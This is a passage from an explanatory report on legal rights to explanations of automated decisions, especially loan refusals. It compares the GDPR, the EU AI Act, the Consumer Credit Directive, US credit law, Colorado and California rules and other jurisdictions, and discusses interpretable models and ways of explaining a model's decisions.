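Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. An Austrian provision supported this argument by generally excluding access to personal data where access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion.

A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Protecting secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

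Secrecy should rarely prevent a short explanation of one decision. If the bank tells the applicant that more time in her job would have changed the result, a competitor learns very little about the model from her letter, although someone who collected thousands of such letters could learn a good deal. Secrecy is a more serious problem when a court or authority wants to verify the explanation, because it may need the model itself.

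### What the AI Act adds

If a loan officer gives real thought to the network's score before refusing, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR, because the decision was not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, even if a person took part. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

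The list is in Annex III and includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide on admission to education, or assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Article 86 also excludes one category on the list, safety components of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.

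The deployer must give the person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The main elements of a loan refusal would presumably include the bank's threshold and anything the loan officer took into account. But Article 86 does not mention the system's logic, so a deployer might try to describe the network's role while revealing little about how it works. That would hardly be a meaningful explanation if the officer had mostly followed the score.

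A bank that bought its network may need the provider's help to explain a result. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard it. Górski notes that these articles concern the relationship between provider and deployer and do not directly address the consumer. They also do not specify which explanation method to use, though researchers have tried scoring the available methods against the Act.

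### Did the 2026 Omnibus postpone Article 86?

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation 2026/1744*, 2026). For the systems listed in Annex III, this law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections include Articles 13 and 14, and the deployer's duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

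Article 86 belongs to a different chapter. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the article's wording and does not include it among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the same start date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone.

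However, a bank could argue that an applicant cannot rely on Article 86 yet. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk, is postponed until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that a bank does not need technical standards to explain a refusal. Her reading seems better, because the bank's would mean that legislators brought into effect a right nobody could yet use.

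Article 111(2) is a more serious difficulty for her. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin to apply, and the Act's definition of an operator includes deployers. The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly after that date. It covers the whole Regulation and so, read literally, Article 86. On that reading, a private bank that starts using a scoring network before 2 December 2027 would owe no explanation under the AI Act until it significantly redesigned the network. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

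A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since recital 39 of the Omnibus justifies it mainly on the ground that providers need time. But a deployer should not assume that the right is fully effective just because its official starting date has passed.

### Loans to consumers

This uncertainty matters less for an ordinary consumer loan, because Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, the Consumer Credit Directive, gives the consumer a separate right to an explanation. The right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so the lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer take the final decision. According to Górski, the lender owes the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also express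 her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and member states had to apply their legislation from 20 November 2026. A lender therefore needs to check the wording of the law in each country where it operates.

Article 18(3) of the directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances. A consumer who learns from the explanation which data the lender used can therefore also judge whether the lender was entitled to use them. The SCHUFA customer who asked what his flat had to do with his finances raised a similar question.

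Article 86 of the AI Act still applies to some credit scoring, although Górski concludes that it applies to none because Article 86(3) makes it give way to rights under other EU laws. It gives way only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right, and the directive protects only people who borrow for private purposes. If a self-employed plumber applies for a loan to buy a van for her business, the bank assesses her creditworthiness as an individual, but the directive does not protect her because she is not a consumer.

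The table applies the three laws to some typical refusals. In each case, the person asks for an explanation and the refusal affects her significantly.

| Decision | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's network refuses a consumer loan by itself | Yes, from the bank | Yes, from the bank | Gives way |
| A bank refuses a consumer loan, as it nearly always does when a bureau's score is low | Yes, from the bureau | Yes, from the bank | Gives way |
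| A loan officer weighs the score among other things and refuses a consumer loan | Probably not | Yes, from the bank | Gives way |
| A loan officer does the same with the plumber's business loan | Probably not | No | Yes, unless Article 111(2) exempts the system |
| A recruiter weighs a system's ranking among other things and rejects a job applicant | Probably not | No | Yes, unless Article 111(2) exempts the system |

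The GDPR entries could change, because in November 2025 the European Commission published a separate proposal to amend data protection law, including Article 22. Under the proposed wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would make automated refusals easier to justify. In March, Niestadt (2026) still described the data package as a proposal in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Omnibus adopted in July does not amend the GDPR, so deployers need to track the data protection proposal separately.

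### How authorities and courts have applied these duties

Data protection authorities have fined companies for failing to explain refusals. On 31 May 2023, Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank had automatically rejected a customer's credit card application despite the customer's good credit history and high income. When the customer asked for the reasons, the bank gave only general information about its scoring. The authority cited Article 15, the safeguards in Article 22 and the GDPR's general principle of transparency. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

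Hamburg's commissioner imposed a larger fine of €492,000 on a financial company in a similar case. According to the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's algorithms had rejected card applications from several customers with good credit standing. The company did not adequately answer these customers when they asked why.

In both cases, the authority penalised the failure to explain. The fines were small compared with the GDPR's maximum for such breaches, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The customers had good records, which gave them a reason to suspect something had gone wrong. An applicant with an average record might have accepted the refusal, so the number of fines is a poor guide to how often companies fail to explain.

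Courts have applied the same articles to work. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court was not persuaded that the staff's role was more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. It also ordered Ola to explain automated decisions, including its scores for how likely a driver was to commit fraud. The companies invoked trade secrecy, but the court still required them to give explanations.

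In a circular on credit scoring dated 11 March 2025, twelve days after the ruling in CK's case, Austria's data protection authority told the trade association for financial services that a blanket description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the answer has to concern the individual's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). The authority also warned that it could fine companies that breached their duty to inform people or failed to cooperate with it.

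The campaign group noyb alleges that the credit agency CRIF often gives cursory or inadequate explanations of its scoring, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

### A checklist for the explanation

A lender can prepare one letter that covers the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, and add the few points that matter under Article 86. Not every law requires every item, but a letter that includes them all should leave few grounds for dispute.

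- The part that the automated system played, and whether a person took or reviewed the decision.
- The personal data that the system used, with the values on record, so that the applicant can spot errors.
- How those data led to this particular result, in plain words. This must describe the procedure that the system really applied, and a formula or a general account of the method is not enough.
- What difference other data would have made, or some equally clear account of which facts mattered.
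- The main elements of the decision that lie outside the network, such as the threshold and any further reasons that a loan officer had.
- The risks of the automated processing and its consequences for the applicant, including any effect on later applications.
- How she can reach a person with the power to review the decision, give her side and contest the result.
- The reason for withholding any information, and the authority or court that will decide whether she may see it.

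## Finding what the law requires in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. A refused loan applicant relies mainly on credit law from the 1970s, which requires reasons whether a loan officer or a neural network turned her down. Her claim therefore doesn't depend on what counts as a "solely" automated decision, a question that can defeat a claim under the GDPR. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will add duties for automated decisions in lending, hiring, housing and other fields.

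### Principal reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and requires them to tell refused applicants why. Under Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9), a lender that refuses credit or worsens the terms of an existing account must send an adverse action notice. For a new loan, it normally has 30 days from receiving the completed application to do so. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

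The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The commentary discourages lenders from listing more than four reasons.

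In the loan example, the bank could give the applicant with the input (1, 0, 1) two reasons from Regulation B's sample form: "length of employment" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The form also lists "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which would be false in her case. The bank does not have to explain how either of the first two factors counted against her, so she could receive a lawful notice and still not know that two years in her job would have got her the loan. In Europe, the Court of Justice requires the lender to explain how it used her data.

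The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons, both designed for a scorecard that awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which she falls furthest below the chosen average.

The choice of comparison group can change which factor counts as the main reason. Suppose an applicant gets 100 points for her payment record and 12 for the age of her oldest bank contract. If people who barely qualified average 130 and 49, she is 30 points short on payment record and 37 short on contract age, so contract age is the main reason. If all applicants average 220 and 40, she is 120 and 28 points short, so her payment record is the main reason.

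A neural network makes the selection harder because its score is usually not a sum of points. In the loan network, time in the job makes no difference unless the applicant also has a high income and a missed payment. The bank first has to calculate a number for each feature, and Regulation B does not prescribe a method.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender, employer, landlord or insurer uses a credit bureau's report to make a decision. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it along with the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. A lender must still give separate reasons under ECOA, because the factors that lowered the score may not be why the lender refused. The Act also lets the applicant get a free copy of her report and dispute it. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, this right may help her more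 than the list of reasons.

### Two withdrawn circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, has stated in two circulars that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving the specific reasons for a refusal. Under *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons. The bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation.

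The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick the closest reason on the sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender regards profession as a sign of future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop or the goods, not just "purchasing history". In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

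The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and dozens of other guidance documents that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from ECOA, which only Congress can change, and from Regulation B, which the bureau can amend only through formal rulemaking. According to the 2023 circular itself, circulars impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the bureau. Even the ban on ticking "the closest identifiable factor" is in the regulation's own commentary.

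Courts enforced the duty long before the circulars. In 1983, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, a federal appeals court held that the sample checklist's phrase "credit references are insufficient" did not adequately explain why the company had refused a man credit. Applicants can still sue under ECOA for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but in 2025 they lost the federal regulator's public commitment to a strict reading, along with examples that lenders could not easily dismiss.

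The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The amendments removed liability under ECOA for neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

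Because of the first change, a gap such as the earlier one between 60 approved men and 40 approved women no longer supports an ECOA claim by itself under the amended regulation. A woman who learns from an explanation that her time in the job counted against her would have to show that the bank chose or applied the rule as a deliberate stand-in for sex. Otherwise, she would have to rely on a state law or, for a home loan, the Fair Housing Act.

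### A state enforces the duty to give accurate reasons

States can act where the federal bureau does not. In July 2025, two months after the bureau withdrew the circulars, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. Her office alleged that Earnest had not properly tested its AI underwriting for unfair effects. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The office also alleged that Earnest gave rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the denials.

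Earnest agreed to pay and to strengthen its testing and oversight. Because no court ruled on the allegations, the case does not establish how accurate a stated reason must be. Still, it gives lenders a practical incentive to keep following the withdrawn circulars, at least in states whose attorneys general take a similar view.

### Colorado's new duty

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before its requirements took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new act omits the earlier law's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed consumer disclosures.

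The act covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, although insurers and many health-care organisations follow separate rules. It applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The act can therefore still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision.

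The deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The deployer must also explain her rights and how to request further information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. It may withhold trade secrets but must tell her that it is doing so.

The person can ask to correct inaccurate data, but not a score or prediction. In the loan example, the applicant could have the stranger's missed payment removed but could not demand that the bank change her score of 0. After the correction, she would still need the bank to reconsider her application. The network would approve it with the corrected input (1, 0, 0).

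The act provides for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the relevant evidence, be able to override the decision and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, so a bank that cannot explain its network to the applicant will also struggle to provide a proper review.

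The notice that lenders already send under the federal ECOA satisfies Colorado's act only if it also contains what Colorado requires. A standard list of reasons is not enough, because it does not describe the network's role. The lender can fix this by briefly stating in the notice that an automated system influenced the decision, what part it played, and how the applicant can exercise her rights.

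### From the act to the attorney general's rules

The act does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons for its decision. The attorney general's office added that requirement in its first formal draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published on 11 August. Under that draft, a notice had to state the principal reasons specifically, citing, for example, the applicant's credit score and length of employment rather than "internal standards or policies".

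The August draft required more than Regulation B does when the reason for a decision was itself a system's output. The deployer had to disclose the score or inference and identify the personal data behind it. In one example, a landlord doubles a tenant's deposit because a system gives the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage. The landlord would have to tell the tenant the score and that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score.

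The office issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to much of it on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The draft required deployers to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, courts and former employers, and presumed that they knew where their suppliers had obtained it. Crenshaw considered this unworkable and wanted deployers to disclose only categories of source. He also opposed letting people obtain their final scores, saying this could help competitors or fraudsters reconstruct a model.

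His objection on sources is partly fair for a deployer that buys data through several intermediaries. But an applicant who is told only that the bank used "public records" cannot tell whom to ask for a correction. The draft therefore gave deployers that did not hold the relevant data fifteen days to list the third parties that did. Crenshaw proposed that they name only their direct supplier, within 45 days, which would often leave the applicant to trace the other suppliers herself.

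Crenshaw also criticised the draft's test for whether a system had influenced a decision. The test presumed influence whenever someone had reviewed the system's output about a person and the decision was consistent with it. A careful reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently would trigger the presumption, although the deployer could rebut it. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of causation, but the presumption makes more sense as a rule about who must produce evidence, because only the deployer can record what its reviewer looked at.

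Consumer advocates wanted stronger rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay filed joint comments, and EPIC testified at the hearing on 26 October. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more specific proposal, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argued that a job applicant has nothing to investigate if she is told only that the employer considered "employment information". If she is told that the record shows four months of relevant experience and the employer required twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement. Such detail would also help the loan applicant, who needs to know the two-year threshold as well as the factor.

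The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter on hiring. Under the rules, a score or recommendation about a person is still presumed to have influenced a decision if the deployer reviews it before or during that decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter had authority to disagree. Deployers drafting notices should use the adopted text, since the August and October drafts have no force.

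A requirement to give reasons for a refusal seems defensible, though a deployer might still challenge the rules by arguing that the attorney general cannot require more than the act does. The act authorises rules that "clarify and implement" its disclosure duties, and the legislature wanted people to receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions. A description of a refusal would hardly be meaningful without the reasons.

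Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, a month before the legislature replaced it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. Because the suit targeted provisions that no longer exist, xAI would probably need new claims to block the 2026 act. Deployers would be unwise to treat the lawsuit as a reason to miss the January deadline.

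Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give a deployer 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A refused applicant cannot sue under the act, but she keeps her rights under ECOA and other laws.

### What California means by logic

California's rules come from its privacy agency and apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. That law covers a business that has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Colorado has no such size thresholds.

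California's rules also cover fewer decisions. They apply only to systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment or health care. A system does not meet this test if a person knows how to interpret its output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If a loan officer reviews the network's score in this way, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's can.

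A consumer can ask for the system's purpose and logic, the outcome, and how the business used the output. The "logic" means how the system processed her information to produce its output, and can include the parameters and the output. If the bank took "parameters" to mean weights and biases, it might send the refused applicant only the eight numbers in its network. Since the right concerns how the system processed her own information, the better reading is that the bank must explain which facts mattered and how.

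The business must also offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions systems. It has ten days to acknowledge a request for access and normally 45 to answer. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment letter from a lenders' trade group, welcomed the same response times in Colorado's August draft.

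However, the rules will help few people who are refused an ordinary consumer loan, because California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That includes most of what a consumer gives a bank when applying for a loan. The rules will matter more to job applicants and tenants, who have no equivalent of Regulation B unless the decision draws on a consumer report.

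### Rights outside the United States and the European Union

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026, permit most such decisions and keep stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". An organisation that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person about it and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. She can still use Article 15 to request meaningful information about the logic involved, but British courts do not have to follow the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on what that information must contain.

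South Korea has two overlapping laws. Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act lets people request an explanation of a fully automated decision, and refuse the decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties for businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and hiring. These businesses must have a plan for explaining results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible. This qualification, which ECOA lacks, could help a provider whose network is hard to explain.

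In China, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights and interests, but it does not specify what the explanation must contain. They can also refuse such a decision if it is made solely by automated means. Under Article 50, they can sue an organisation that rejects their request.

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets a person request a review of a solely automated decision, expressly including one about their credit profile, and clear information about its criteria and procedures. If the organisation withholds this information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. In 2019, Brazil removed the requirement that a human carry out the review.

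India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains no right to an explanation of an automated decision. People can ask an organisation for a summary of their data and how it processes the data, and can have errors corrected. The organisation must also ensure that data it is likely to use for a decision about someone are accurate and complete. These provisions would help with the stranger's missed payment but would not oblige the bank to reveal that it was the reason for the refusal. They take effect in May 2027 under rules the government issued in November 2025.

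### Duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | Specific, accurate principal reasons | Usually 30 days after a completed application | Private lawsuit; action by regulators or state attorneys general |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | A system materially influences an adverse decision in a covered field | The decision, the system's role and the person's rights; details of the system and data on request | 30 days after the decision | Correction; human review where commercially reasonable; enforcement by the attorney general |
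| California: privacy rules | A system substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Purpose, logic, outcome and use of the output, on request | Normally 45 days after the request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions; enforcement by state authorities |
| UK: data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; its logic on request | Normally one month for an access request | Human intervention; right to contest; complaint to the regulator |
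| South Korea: privacy law and AI Basic Act | A fully automated decision, or high-impact AI | An explanation on request; a provider's plan for explaining results and main criteria | Set by decree for privacy requests | Refusal of some automated decisions; government orders |
| China: Article 24 | An automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | An explanation, with no detailed list of contents | None in the article | Refusal of a solely automated decision; lawsuit |
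| Brazil: Article 20 | A solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | Criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets | None in the article | Review, possibly automated; audit by the authority |
| India: 2023 data protection act | Processing of personal data, whether or not a decision follows | A summary of the data and processing, without reasons for a decision | Up to 90 days for a grievance | Correction; complaint to the Data Protection Board |

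## Choosing the model and the question to be answered

A lender can meet some of these legal demands by using a model that people can read directly. If it uses a deep network instead, it needs to compute an explanation separately. No statute specifies that computation, so someone has to decide which mathematical question stands in for phrases such as "principal reasons".

### The case for readable models

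The bank in the loan example could have used a scorecard instead of a network. The scorecard would give 1 point for a high income, 1 point for more than two years in the job and −2 points for a missed payment, and the bank would approve anyone with a total of at least 0. This gives the same decision as the network for all eight inputs. The refused applicant would see that she scored −1 and that staying in her job past two years would raise her score to 0.

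Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they cannot be fully faithful to the network. If an explanation matched the network on every input, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the network. If it matches on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person reading it cannot tell whether her own case is among them.

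Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that used only those could produce the same pattern.

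The objection is strong against an explanation that imitates a whole model, but weaker against a statement about one output. The statement "With a missed payment and a newer job, you would have been refused whatever your income" is exactly true of the loan network, though it is far from being a copy of the network.

Some of Rudin's other reasons do not depend on faithfulness. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also does not account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see what went into it may not realise this, let alone know how far to adjust for it.

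### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin rejects the common claim that black boxes predict better on tabular data, meaning rows and columns of meaningful features such as income. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that adds up separate effects. It won a prize, and she reports that readable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

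Rudin suggests a reason for such results. Any data set is finite, so many different models may fit it about equally well. If this group of models (the "Rashomon set") is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one. This is a conjecture, and she accepts that finding the readable model can take a lot of computation and expert staff.

Results from 2026 mostly support her. The explainable boosting machine, a leading readable method, learns a curve for each feature and joint effects for some pairs of features, then adds them all up. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares it with a neural network and other models, but on only one medical task. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, the neural network 0.8432, and the best model, a large pretrained one, 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine assessed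 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the pretrained model took about 19 minutes.

A lender that tries one readable method and finds it worse has little evidence that other readable methods would be worse too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 such methods with one another on 216 real data sets. On yes-or-no problems, no method was consistently best, and the properties of a data set did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods that search for an especially simple model took much longer to train.

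Requiring a model to be short as well as readable slightly reduces its accuracy. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested a compact readable method on 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The method's average AUC was within 1.4 percentage points of that of models that combine many decision trees, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer components. The explainable boosting machine did slightly better than the compact method but needed a much larger table of values. A bank might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy, but it should acknowledge the loss.

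### Images, text and event histories

A points table doesn't work for images, because a single pixel means nothing. Rudin instead recommends prototype networks, which compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network scores how closely the bird's head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, then adds up the weighted scores. She reports that these networks are harder to train but about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. The explanation is faithful because the network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer. However, a deep network still computes the similarities, so a viewer can see that it rated two throats as similar but not why.

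Her argument is weakest for text, where no readable model comes close to the abilities of large language models. Some new lending networks are more like these models than like a scorecard. Revolut's, for example, process long histories of payments and taps in an app. To use a readable model, someone would first have to summarise each history as meaningful features, and tests on ordinary tables do not show how much accuracy this would lose.

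Rudin proposes two rules. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The other would only require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems a better starting point for lending, because it would produce the missing evidence about the accuracy of readable models.

### Which models a computer can explain quickly

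In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) judge models by how long a computer needs to explain them, rather than by whether a person can read them. They compare single models with ensembles, in which many models vote. In the table, "easy" means the time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. "Hard" means no known method achieves this in every case, and most computer scientists believe none can. A linear model is a scorecard with a threshold, and a Shapley value is a standard measure of how much a feature contributed.

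| Task | One decision tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether given features settle the decision | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Find the smallest set of features that does | hard | hard | easy | hard |
| Find the fewest features whose change would reverse it | easy | hard | easy | hard |
| Calculate a feature's Shapley value | easy | hard | hard | hard |

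The scorecard shows why a single linear model is usually easy to explain. To check whether the missed payment and newer job are enough to guarantee refusal, the bank gives the applicant the best possible value for her income. The total is −2 + 0 + 1 = −1, so the bank would refuse her whatever she earned. This shortcut fails for an ensemble, because the best value for one model may be the worst for another. Shapley values are hard to compute even for one linear model because here they explain the yes-or-no decision, whereas each feature's contribution to the total is easy to read from the points.

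Combining just two linear models makes explanation hard. For combinations of decision trees, Bassan and colleagues find that several kinds of explanation are easy when there are few trees, but that making each tree smaller does not help when there are many. Even a single neural network is hard to explain.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular decision may be quick to explain even when the general task is hard. Fast computation also does not guarantee a readable model, since an applicant could not follow a decision tree with ten thousand branches that a computer handles easily.

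### Three questions behind the legal words

Even with a scorecard, the bank has to choose what to tell the applicant. The options are sufficiency, contribution and reversal, which all have formal definitions. Let f be the model's decision and x the applicant's input.

- A set of features S is sufficient if f gives the same decision for every input that agrees with x on S.
- A contribution method gives each feature a number. The Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which one could reveal the features.
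- Reversal asks for the fewest features whose values, if changed, could make f give a different decision.

The answers can differ, as they do for a second applicant with a low income, a newer job and a missed payment. The Shapley values assume that all eight possible inputs are equally likely, and a negative value means that a feature counts against approval.

| Question | Refused applicant (1, 0, 1) | Second applicant (0, 0, 1) |
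|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Newer job and missed payment | Missed payment, with either low income or newer job |
| Contribution | Income +2/24, job −7/24, missed payment −10/24 | Income −2/24, job −2/24, missed payment −11/24 |
| Reversal | Over two years in the job, or no missed payment | No missed payment |

The bank could truthfully tell the second applicant that her low income and missed payment were sufficient for the refusal. If she then found a better-paid job, the bank would still refuse her because the job would be new. An answer based on reversal would mention only the missed payment, which she cannot undo. The contributions include all three facts but do not show that a higher income and more time in the job would help her only if she had both.

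The phrase "principal reasons" in US credit law most naturally refers to contribution. It implies that some reasons count for more than others, and the official commentary ranks factors by how many points the applicant lost on each. But "reason" can also refer to reversal, since people call something a reason when the result would have been different without it.

The AI Act's phrase "main elements of the decision taken" fits sufficiency well because it suggests the few facts that together produced the result, though a ranking would fit almost as well. The word "decision" also covers the bank's threshold, which is fixed in all three questions.

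The phrase "logic involved" in the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive suggests a rule connecting data to result. A sufficient set provides such a rule: "anyone with these facts is refused". Yet the Court of Justice suggested that a reversal might be enough. Górski notes that the phrase could cover anything from a bare notice that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. He also reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had required only the weights that apply across all cases. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling excludes such answers but still allows all three questions.

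The laws also do not specify which values the other features may take, how likely each value is, or which applicant to use for comparison. These choices can change the answer, so a bank could pick the ones that suit it. Where the wording of the law leaves a choice open, the purpose of the explanation is a better guide. Someone checking her record needs the facts that settled the result, and someone planning to reapply needs the changes that would reverse it. The bank could give the refused applicant both by saying that her missed payment and newer job led to the refusal, and that she would have got the loan if either had been different.

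### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

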